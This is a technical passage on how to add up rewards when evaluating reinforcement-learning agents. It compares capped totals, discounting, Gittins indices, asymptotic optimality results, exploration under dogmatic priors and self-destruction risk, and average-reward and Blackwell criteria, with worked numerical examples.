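When rewards can't be negative, an agent that learns nothing can still raise its total by continuing to act. Hernández-Orallo considers this a more serious problem than the importance of early actions. He wants a random agent to have the same expected score regardless of how long the test lasts or how fast the agent acts.

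Hernández-Orallo is concerned about tests that stop after a fixed amount of clock time. Suppose an agent gets 0.001 each time it presses the correct one of two buttons, for up to 1,000 presses. In one minute, a random agent makes 100 presses and earns 0.05 on average. A careful agent makes 30 presses, all correct, and earns 0.03. He expects that a child or a chimpanzee in such a test would generally act fast but rashly.

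This criticism is fair for timed tests, but it matters much less for Υ, which assumes endless runs. Giving both agents the same number of presses also solves the problem here. After 1,000 presses, the random agent has an expected total of 0.5, and the careful one has 1. Hernández-Orallo is reluctant to fix the number of steps, because a test of unknown agents could then last milliseconds or years. He prefers "balanced" environments, which have penalties as well as rewards and give a random agent an expected total of zero.

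### What the cap rules out

If rewards are never negative, the cap rules out rewarding exploration by at least a fixed positive amount on an unlimited number of steps. Suppose n steps each give a reward of at least ε > 0. The total is then at least nε, and since it can't exceed 1, n can't exceed 1/ε. At most 100 steps can give a reward of 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can give 0.001 or more.

A lasting gain from exploration therefore can't add the same amount of reward at every step. In the earlier example, agent A earns 0.9 at every step, while agent B earns 0.2 for 80 steps and 1.0 from then on. Under the cap, B could earn 0.1 more than A on at most ten steps. The designer has to shrink the rewards or end the run. Either way, as Hernández-Orallo says, nearly all the reward comes in some initial stretch of the run.

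However, the cap doesn't limit how long that initial stretch is. The next table shows A and B in five reward-summable environments. In each one, the designer multiplies the original rewards by weights that add up to 1.

| How the environment spreads its weight | Share of weight after step 80 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at every step | about 10⁻²⁴ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Shrinks by 1% at every step | 45% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
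| Equal for 640 steps, then nothing | 87.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal for 1,000 steps, then nothing | 92% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Equal for 10,000 steps, then nothing | 99.2% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If s is the share of weight that falls after exploration, B's total is 0.2 + 0.8s, so B wins if s is greater than 0.875. This is the break-even rule with s in place of γ⁸⁰, and the evaluator can check it before running any agent.

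A single late reward keeps its full value under the cap. A plan that takes 1,000 steps and then earns a reward of 1 has a total of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same reward is worth 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. If a short-sighted agent could take 0.01 at the start and end the run, it would score about 230 times as much as the long plan under discounting, but only a hundredth as much under the undiscounted capped sum. The cap does penalise exploration when little of the reward is left to earn afterwards.

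Late rewards count for less in Υ as a whole because they take longer to describe. A program that gives its reward at step n has to specify n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The weight of such environments therefore need fall no faster than about 1/(n log² n), much like the near-harmonic discount in Hutter's table. At that rate, moving the reward from step 1,000 to step 10,000 divides the weight by about 18, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 would divide it by about 10³⁹. Hernández-Orallo is right that the measure discounts delay, but it does so very gently, and an evaluator who chooses the environments by hand doesn't have to apply this discount.

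The 1/ε argument requires that rewards are never negative. Alexander and colleagues allow rewards from −1 to 1 and require only that every agent's expected total converges to a value between −1 and 1. An environment could then give a reward of 1 followed by a reward of −1, and repeat this a million times before stopping, so that the agent receives a million large rewards but a total of zero. A permanent steady gain is still impossible, because the expected total can't converge unless the expected reward per step goes to zero.

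### When both agents reach the ceiling

Legg and Veness point out that there is generally no way to tell whether a program will keep its total reward within the cap. It might give no reward for a million steps and then give a reward of 5. A designer can enforce the cap by adding a counter that stops all rewards once the total reaches 1. This makes any environment with non-negative rewards reward-summable, but it gives the same result as a score ceiling, above which further reward doesn't raise the reported score.

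Suppose the designer divides the rewards of agents A and B by 100 and adds such a counter. A now earns 0.009 per step, and B earns 0.002 for 80 steps and 0.01 after that. A reaches the limit at step 112. B has 0.16 after its exploration, needs another 84 steps, and reaches the limit at step 164. A is ahead at every step before that, and both have a score of 1 from then on, so B's better policy never gives it a higher score than A.

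Without a cap, B would catch up with A at step 640, when both would have a total reward of 5.76. A useful cap has to be higher than 5.76. If the cap is 10, B reaches it at step 1,064 and A at step 1,112. Their final scores are still equal, so the evaluator also has to report how many steps each agent took to reach the cap.

Capping the total reward can be right if further reward has no value. In the examples so far, the charging robot's battery was too big to fill. If it holds only 5 units, the slow charger fills it in 10 steps, while the known fast charger takes 15, including the walk. If it holds 50 units, the slow charger takes 100 steps and the fast one 60. With the smaller battery, the robot should stay at the slow charger, and a score that stops at 5 units is correct.

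Caps also affect exploration when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a short-sighted agent always gets a total reward of 0.6, while an exploring agent gets 1.5 or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. If the evaluator caps each run at 1, the explorer's average falls to 0.5, below the short-sighted agent's score. If the evaluator caps the average instead, the explorer keeps its 0.75. A report should therefore state whether the cap applies to each run or to the average.

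If the environment keeps giving rewards after the agent reaches the cap, the log contains all the rewards, and the evaluator can recalculate the scores without the cap. If a counter stops the rewards at the cap, the log lacks the data for this calculation, and an agent that is still learning gets no more reward feedback.

### Whether long horizons are harder to learn

Learning theorists cap the total reward at 1 so that they can compare tasks of different lengths on the same scale. They want to know whether an agent needs more experience to learn a long task than a short one. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the largest possible total grows with the length of the task, and so does the size of a typical error. A long task can then look harder just because the numbers are bigger.

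In the standard setting, the agent plays many episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Theorists ask how many episodes it needs to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. They compare this problem with the contextual bandit, in which each episode has only one step, so the agent never has to plan ahead.

Researchers generally saw long horizons as very challenging, yet the best known bounds hardly depended on the horizon. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions in these bounds made the problem look easier than it was. In *Open Problem* (2018), they asked whether a proof without those assumptions could show that longer tasks need more episodes.

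Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) write in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* that most earlier work limited the reward at each step of an H-step episode to 1/H. This keeps the total at most 1 but excludes a single large reward at the end of a long plan. Capping only the total allows such rewards, and Zhang and colleagues consider this more natural for tasks with rare rewards, which researchers often consider hard. They state Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture as a minimum of about SAH/ε² episodes, H times the requirement for a contextual bandit.

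According to Zhang and colleagues, Wang and others refuted the conjecture in 2020 with a method for which the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of H. The method otherwise needed far more episodes, and its running time was exponential. Zhang and colleagues then found an efficient algorithm that comes close to the bandit requirement. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its last column shows only relative sizes.

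| Result | Episodes | With S = 100, A = 4, ε = 0.01, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a contextual bandit | SA/ε² | 4 million |
| Conjectured minimum for H steps | SAH/ε² | 4 billion |
| Method of Wang and others | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Algorithm of Zhang and colleagues | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 8 million |

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so the agent explores them until it has enough data. The cap helps because a total reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, regardless of the number of steps, H. Their proof bounds the uncertainty over a whole episode at once, whereas most earlier proofs worked backwards step by step, which introduced factors of H.

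They also bound the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, including while it explores. Over K episodes, the regret is at most about √(SAK) + S²A, again without constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions and 4 million episodes, this comes to 80,000, or 0.02 per episode. The bounds for earlier efficient algorithms were informative only if the number of episodes was much larger than H. Zhang and colleagues, citing Jiang and Agarwal, consider the opposite case more interesting for tasks such as control, where an episode can be very long.

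These results measure experience in episodes, not steps. Eight million episodes of 1,000 steps are 8 billion steps, so a longer task still takes more time. The results also assume that the agent can start again after each episode. Agents A and B get only one run, in which they have to recover what they lose by exploring, so an evaluator can't use the bounds to predict which of them will win.

Fixing the total at 1 also changes what counts as a good result, because ε becomes a fraction of the total. Suppose each step can give a reward of up to 1 and the user wants to lose at most 1 unit of reward per episode, regardless of its length. On the capped scale, ε is then 1/H, and the first term of the bound becomes SAH², which is 400 million episodes for the example in the table. Longer episodes add little difficulty only if the user can accept losing a fixed percentage of the total reward.

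The number of states, S, can also depend on the horizon. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, 20 steps give about a million sequences. The algorithm avoids trying them all because states recur, and what it learns about a state at step 5 still applies at step 500. But if a 1,000-step plan passes through 1,000 different states, S is at least 1,000, so the requirement grows with the length of the plan. It also grows if the effects of actions change from step to step, which adds an unavoidable factor of √H to the regret.

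The bounds apply to a particular algorithm that keeps a table of states, and agents that use neural networks may do much worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that such agents commonly have difficulty when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, because the learning algorithm applies it to every decision along the way without identifying which ones mattered. The survey cites an experiment in which agents with such rare feedback settled into safe, repetitive behaviour, but treats this as one example of failure, not a general law about long tasks. An agent may therefore never learn to obtain a reward of 1 at step 1,000, even if that reward keeps its full value in the score.

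## Checking that exploration still pays

Agent B was certain to find a better policy, but most exploring agents are not. Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. An untried action has probability p of giving a reward of 1 at every step and otherwise always gives 0, and trying it once reveals which.

An agent that keeps to the known action has a normalised score of 0.6. If it tries the other action first, it scores 1 with probability p. Otherwise it loses one step's reward, goes back to the known action and scores 0.6γ. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if

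p + 0.6γ(1−p) > 0.6

| Chance p that the untried action is good | Trying pays if γ is above | Steps that must remain without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.926 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.9933 | 149 |
| 0.001 | 0.99933 | 1,499 |

Both thresholds come from the same comparison. With probability p the try gains 0.4 at every step, and with probability 1−p it loses 0.6 once. Let W be the total weight of the remaining steps, including the current one, divided by the weight of the current step. Trying pays when 0.4pW is more than 0.6(1−p), or W > 1.5(1−p)/p, which is 13.5 for p = 0.1. Without discounting, W is the number of steps left. With geometric discounting it is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). (Under quadratic weights it is k+1 at step k, so trying beats never trying only from step 13 onwards.)

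At γ = 0.99, W is 100, and trying raises the agent's expected score only if p is above about 1.5%. The agent therefore maximises its score by ignoring a 1% chance of a permanent improvement, even when it could check in a single step. An evaluator who thinks it should have checked needs to use a larger γ.

### What an untried option is worth

An evaluator can also fix γ and calculate the reward λ at which the known action is exactly as good as trying the other one. Setting p + λγ(1−p) equal to λ gives λ = p/(1−γ(1−p)). For p = 0.1, λ is 0.10 at γ = 0, 0.53 at γ = 0.9, 0.69 at γ = 0.95 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99. The untried action's average reward is 0.1 in every case, so the amount by which λ exceeds 0.1 is the value of finding out whether that action is good.

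This break-even payment is the Gittins index of the untried action. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest discounted average reward that an agent can get from one option by choosing when to stop. In this example, the best time to stop is after one failed try.

Gittins showed in 1979 that in a bandit problem with discounting, an agent gets the highest expected return by always choosing the option with the highest index. An exact solution is otherwise intractable in most cases, according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017). An evaluator can use this rule to calculate the best possible score in a small bandit test, but *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that certain conditions must hold, including that the options are independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others.

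The result also requires geometric discounting and an endless run. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) credits Berry and Fristedt's 1985 book with showing that it generally fails for other discount functions, and gives an example with two steps left. One option has an expected payout of 0, and the other is half as uncertain (a variance of 1/2 instead of 1). The index rule takes the less uncertain option once its expected payout is above about 0.082, but the best policy does so only above about 0.116. The error seems to be small in practice, since the index rule and the best policy behaved almost identically in simulations with two options and short horizons.

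### How an optimal agent gets stuck

When payouts are random, one try doesn't reveal which machine is better, so an optimal agent in a bandit problem can settle permanently on the worse one at any γ below 1. Suppose machine A is known to pay 0.6 per step. Machine B pays either 1 or nothing. It pays 1 on 80% of tries if it is good and on 40% if it is bad. The agent starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely.

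A failure on B is three times as likely if B is bad (60%) as if B is good (20%), so each failure divides the odds that B is good by three. If B is good, using it gains the agent at most 0.2 per step, or 0.2/(1−γ) in total. If B is bad, one more try loses 0.2. So another try can't be worthwhile once the odds that B is good fall below 1−γ.

At γ = 0.99, five failures in a row are enough to make the agent give up on B, because they cut the odds that B is good to 1 in 243. The agent then switches to A, where it learns nothing about B, so it never goes back. A good machine starts with five failures in 1 run out of 3,125. At γ = 0.9, three failures are enough, and a good machine starts with three in 1 run out of 125. At γ = 0.999, it takes seven, or 1 run in 78,125. The agent may also give up sooner or after a different unlucky sequence, so the real chance of getting stuck is at least this high.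 Raising γ lowers that chance, but it reaches zero only at γ = 1.

Rothschild proved in 1974 that learning can remain incomplete in this way for two machines that each either pay or don't. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) describes later extensions by Banks and Sundaram and by Brezzi and Lai, and notes that all these results depend on discounting. Kelly showed in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the index rule leads to complete learning.

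In the unlucky runs, the agent receives 0.6 per step forever, although another machine would give 0.8. No other policy has a higher expected score, so this agent is optimal under the evaluation even though it has stopped learning. If the evaluation is meant to find agents that eventually discover the better option, a discounted score isn't enough by itself.

### Optimality in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for whether an agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Let V(t) be the normalised discounted reward that the agent can expect from step t onwards, and V*(t) the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in some class,

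V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps up to t goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Suppose the best action gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and an agent with γ = 0.9 takes an action with no reward at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each of these steps its value is 0.06 below the optimum, so the agent is not strongly optimal, but it is weakly optimal. It takes the unrewarded action only 20 times in the first million steps, and its average gap over that time is about 0.00001.

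Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal across all deterministic environments that a computer program can produce, whichever computable discount function is used. Their proof uses two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives none. A strongly optimal agent may try "down" occasionally, but after some step T it can never take "down" for a long stretch, because its value would fall too far. At γ = 0.99, 29 steps in a row would be too many, since they carry a quarter of the remaining discount weight.

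A second environment is identical up to step T, after which 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never plays 29 in a row, so it never detects the difference and its value stays at 1/2, while going straight for the reward is worth about 3/4. An agent has to keep exploring to find such rewards, but an agent that never stops exploring can't be strongly optimal.

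Weak optimality allows some exploration for ever, but whether it allows enough depends on the discount. With geometric discounting the horizon stays the same length, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of possible environments and normally acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step t it has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. These bursts take up roughly 100 of the first million steps. They must keep getting longer because a single lucky burst has to cover every future step that matters at a given level of accuracy, and the agent aims for ever greater accuracy.

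Under quadratic weights, the horizon at step t is t steps, so a proper exploration starting at step 1,000 lasts until step 2,000, and one starting at step 1,000,000 lasts until step 2,000,000. By the time each one ends, it has taken up half of the agent's life. If the agent keeps exploring this way, its average gap never goes to zero, but if it stops, it can miss a reward that only a longer exploration would find. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that even weak optimality is impossible in this case.

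This result is a problem for an evaluator who chose a growing horizon to encourage far-sighted behaviour. A longer horizon makes discoveries more valuable, but the agent also needs longer to rule out that something better exists. Capping the total reward at 1 doesn't avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold under such a cap, but their positive result no longer does.

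Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic computable agent is weakly optimal. Given the agent's program, a designer can write an environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent takes. They don't consider this fatal, because such an environment has to be about as complex as the agent and adversarial to it, and most environments aren't.

### Agents that explore at random

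*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. This is compatible with the 2011 result because the agent acts partly at random and its horizon has to be bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

The 2011 proof depends on finding a step T after which the agent never explores for long, and hiding the prize there. A random policy may have no such step. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, about 28 times in the first trillion, and the average keeps growing without limit. But the chance that it explores at step t goes to zero as t grows, and so does the loss from exploring, because the agent's value is an average over its own random choices.

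Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), considers "expeditions" of every length at each step. An expedition is a plan chosen to teach Inq as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next action, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)) for an expedition of m steps. The limit is 1/2 for one step and 1/1,100 for ten. The rest of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward. Given its initial beliefs, Inq has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less.

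The guarantee doesn't cover agents with growing horizons. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that strong optimality is impossible for such agents, because what they need to predict may grow faster than they can learn it. The guarantee also sets no limit on how long Inq may take to approach optimal behavior. Inq decides randomly at every step whether to continue an expedition, so its chance of finishing a ten-step expedition through these random choices alone is at most (1/1,100)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹ per attempt.

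Inq did reasonably well in practice. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in grid worlds with one hidden reward dispenser, using γ = 0.99 and agents that planned six steps ahead. They compared it with two weakly optimal agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a gradually falling threshold. The Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again.

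Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp both beat Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues think that the Thompson agent often sampled an environment whose dispenser was too far away for its six-step planning and then moved at random, while visiting new cells always had value for the other two agents. BayesExp and Thompson sampling have the same kind of long-run guarantee despite this difference in scores, so an evaluator can't use such guarantees to predict scores in a test of realistic length.

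### Beliefs that prevent exploration

In the one-try example, the agent loses only one step if the try fails. Suppose instead that a failed try ends all reward. Trying then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p at every γ, and trying is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6. Raising γ no longer helps, because it increases the weight of the possible loss as much as that of the possible gain.

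An agent can behave this way in a safe environment if it believes that exploring is dangerous. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to environments that seem normal while the agent follows a particular policy, but give no further reward once it departs from that policy. If all other environments have a combined weight of ε, departing is worth at most ε, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from it. With a policy worth 0.6, even ε = 0.5 is enough to stop all exploration. The agent never finds out that it is wrong, because the two kinds of environment look the same until it departs from the policy.

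*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) applies this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and initially gives more weight to simpler ones. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit machine with an expected reward above zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) warns that the problem may be worse for agents whose beliefs about the world are tied to beliefs about their own behaviour. Such an agent may treat its departure from its policy alone as strong evidence that it lives in a world with little reward.

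Less extreme beliefs can also end exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a 50% chance to "never" and a 25% chance to "from the start". Trying the second action at once and returning to the first if it fails is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief in "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the second action again, even if that action starts giving rewards at step 101.

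Laurent Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". As Leike reports, Orseau proved that for every Bayesian agent of this kind, there is a computable environment in which the agent's value stays 1/2 below the optimum after a certain step.

The discount does matter if the agent can recover from any mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent in such an environment becomes optimal in the long run if its horizon keeps growing, but if its horizon is bounded, a bad prior can keep it from becoming optimal. For example, the agent might believe that trying something new would mean 1,000 steps without reward. At γ = 0.99, those steps always hold 99.996% of the remaining weight. Under quadratic weights, they hold only 0.1% at step 1,000,000, so a modest chance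 of a lasting gain is then worth the loss.

A designer can also build the same bias into a test by choosing environments that punish exploration. Leike shows that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends heavily on how it weights environments. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, the weights can be chosen to give it a score close to the maximum. So even after setting γ carefully, an evaluator still has to check how many of the test environments penalise an agent for trying something new.

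### When exploration destroys the agent

The belief that exploration is dangerous is sometimes correct. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that, in a sufficiently difficult environment, a strongly optimal agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call losing this ability incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose it only by losing many of its other abilities.

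The proof starts from the same hidden prizes that make long-run optimality hard to achieve. If an agent has tried a course of action only a limited number of times, there is a computable environment, consistent with everything it has seen, in which one more try leads to the highest possible reward forever. A strongly optimal agent has to succeed in that environment too, so it must keep trying every course of action, including the destructive ones. If each attempt at a destructive one has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 such attempts is less than 1%.

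The theorem assumes that the true environment never lets an agent earn close to the maximum reward indefinitely, since an agent that had found a way to do this could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about dangers that the agent regularly has the chance to run into. Both results concern agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so they don't show that an agent with reliable information about which actions are dangerous has to try those actions.

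Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for destroying itself. Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, and once it has destroyed itself, no policy can do better from there. An agent that destroys itself at the first step and earns nothing afterwards is therefore strongly optimal. An evaluator should also score the whole run from the first step, so that the lost reward is counted. Restarting the environment after each episode can also hide the danger, because the agent then loses only the reward from the rest of that episode.

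Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control when it expects to learn enough from the mentor, and otherwise maximises its expected reward. With a bounded horizon, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. They tested it in a 10 × 10 grid with traps that give a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor. It also did better than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps.

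The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee's guarantee is also weaker than asymptotic optimality, since it may never find anything better than what the mentor does. Cohen and colleagues add that Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and that Mentee can still make a fatal mistake while pursuing reward.

### Comparing the best policies with and without exploration

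Before running any agents, an evaluator can check whether a proposed score favours exploration. The evaluator finds the best policy that explores and the best policy that never does, then compares their expected scores under the intended discount, run length and cap. The next table shows these scores for the one-try example with p = 0.1.

| Proposed score | Never try | Try once |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted at γ = 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
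| Discounted at γ = 0.99 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| Undiscounted reward per step, 10 steps | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Undiscounted reward per step, 1,000 steps | 0.600 | 0.639 |
| Undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, with a score ceiling of 600 per run | 600 | 599.5 |
| γ = 0.99, with rewards of 6 and 10 clipped to 1 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| γ = 0.99, if a failed try ends all reward | 0.600 | 0.100 |

The score ceiling and the clipping both remove the gain from exploring but leave the loss. The ceiling would have to be above about 605 for exploring to be worthwhile. In the last row, the low score for exploring is correct if the real job carries the same risk. If the real job is safe and only the simulator ends the run after a mistake, the evaluator should change the simulator.

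The result depends on p, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation for several values of p. It also helps to list the good and bad cases separately, because a policy that is best on average can still do worse than others in particular cases, as *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* points out for bandits. At γ = 0.99, trying the untried action scores 1 if it is good and 0.594 if it is bad, compared with 0.6 for not trying it.

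In a small environment, a program can find both policies exactly by treating what the agent has learned so far as part of its situation. For larger environments, the evaluator can write an exploring policy by hand. If it beats the best non-exploring policy, exploration raises the score. If it doesn't, a better exploring policy still might, so the evaluator also needs an upper limit, the score of an agent that knows the answer from the start. In the one-try example, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the informed agent doesn't beat the best non-exploring policy either, as happens with the ceiling of 600, no exploring policy can.

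Even when exploring raises the average score, the difference may be too small to detect in a test. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, exploring gains 0.035 on average, but the score varies a lot between runs because the explorer finds the better action in only one run in ten. The evaluator needs about 50 runs before the expected gain is twice its standard error. At γ = 0.999 and p = 0.01, the gain is only 0.0034, and the evaluator needs about 550 runs.

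## Other ways to add up rewards

If the best exploring policy scores below the best policy that never explores, the evaluator can change the discount, the cap, or the rule for adding up rewards. Several other rules remove the penalty on exploration, but each also removes a penalty that the evaluator may want to keep.

### Average reward

Average reward is the long-run reward per step, with no discounting:

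U = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)/m as m → ∞

Agent A earns 0.9 at every step, so its average reward is 0.9. Agent B earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps and 1.0 per step from then on, so its average reward after m ≥ 80 steps is 1 − 64/m. This average is 0.99 after 6,400 steps and approaches 1.0 as m grows.

B would still have an average reward of 1.0 if it explored for a million steps. So would an agent that did nothing for a million steps and then earned 1.0 per step, although its total reward would not reach A's until step 10 million. Hutter points out that no finite initial stretch affects the average, and considers this a problem. Permanent losses of reward per step do lower the average by their full amount. If B damages itself while exploring and can earn only 0.8 per step afterwards, its average reward is 0.8 and A ranks first.

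The average may also never converge. Suppose an agent earns 1 on the first step, 0 on each of the next two, 1 on each of the next four, 0 on each of the next eight, and so on. Its average reward per step keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, however long the evaluation runs.

### Always waiting one more step

In Hutter's waiting game, acting at step k gives the agent a single reward of (k−1)/k, so waiting one more step always increases the reward by 1/(k(k+1)). An agent with no last step therefore keeps waiting and never collects anything.

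Under average reward, acting at any step scores 0, the same as never acting, because a single reward averaged over infinitely many steps is zero. If acting at step k instead gives (k−1)/k at every step from then on, the average reward is (k−1)/k. It is then again always better to wait longer, although an agent that always waits still gets 0.

Discounting solves the problem in both versions. At step k, acting now is worth (k−1)/k and waiting one more step is worth γk/(k+1), so waiting is better only while k is below 1/√(1−γ). The agent acts at about step 10 with γ = 0.99 and at about step 100 with γ = 0.9999. A fixed run length also works if the reward is lasting. In a run of N steps, the best time to act is around step √N. For N = 10,000, the agent acts around step 100 and earns a total reward of about 9,800. An evaluator who reports the undiscounted reward per step over a stated number of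 steps therefore avoids the endless wait in this version.

### When average and discounted value agree

Hutter proved that if average reward converges, and the normalised discounted value from step k onwards, V(k), converges as k goes to infinity, then the two limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, and for any discount function whose weights never increase and have a finite sum.

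If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, V(k) has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the converse holds. Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions, so with them either both limits exist or neither does. The next table applies these results to three patterns of reward.

| Reward pattern | Undiscounted reward per step | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
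|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | settles at 1/2 | swings between 0.47 and 0.53 | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |
| Alternating runs of 1s and 0s, of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | settles at 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |
| Alternating runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | settles at 1/2 |

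Geometric discounting has a constant horizon, so a long enough run of 1s or 0s fills it. A horizon that grows with the agent's age keeps covering many runs, unless the runs grow just as fast.

The theorem doesn't raise B's discounted score from step 1. As k increases, scoring starts later, and when it starts at step 81, B's discounted value is 1.0 at any γ. Hernández-Orallo remarks that Hutter has to remove infinitely many steps from the start to show the equivalence.

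### Whether discounting defines an objective

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that average reward should replace discounting in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. They start from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one whose discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. But agents in large environments use neural networks or other approximations, which can't represent every policy.

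Suppose a robot's network can't distinguish two rooms, so the robot has to turn the same way in both. Turning left is better in one room and turning right in the other. Neither policy is better in every state, so the definition doesn't identify a best one. To rank them, someone has to decide how much weight to give each room.

Naik and colleagues consider several ways of weighting the states. Counting only the starting state gives the early part of the agent's life too much importance, in their view, since the agent may never return there. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends in it. The discount then drops out:

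(1−γ) × (average discounted value over those states) = average reward, for any γ below 1

If the agent starts in a state drawn from its own long-run distribution, its expected reward is the same at every later step, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same expected weighted total.

Despite this equation, ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately. In Naik and colleagues' example, going left gives a reward of 1 at once, and going right gives 2 after five steps. If both routes return to the start after five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth, going right averages 0.4 per step and going left 0.2. A discounted agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.84.

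In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) accept discounting where it is part of the environment, for example because of interest or a constant risk of shutdown. They consider it problematic in other cases and emphasise the benefits of average reward.

For an evaluator, the claim in Naik and colleagues' title matters less than their objection to scoring agents from a starting state. A test with a fixed start and a fixed γ gives each agent one expected score, so the evaluator can rank any two agents, whatever networks they use. The evaluator still has to justify giving early rewards more weight, which is easy for a job that starts once and may be cut short but hard for a data centre's cooling system that runs for years.

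### Blackwell optimality

One possible compromise is to raise γ towards 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state for all γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that such a policy exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions if what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

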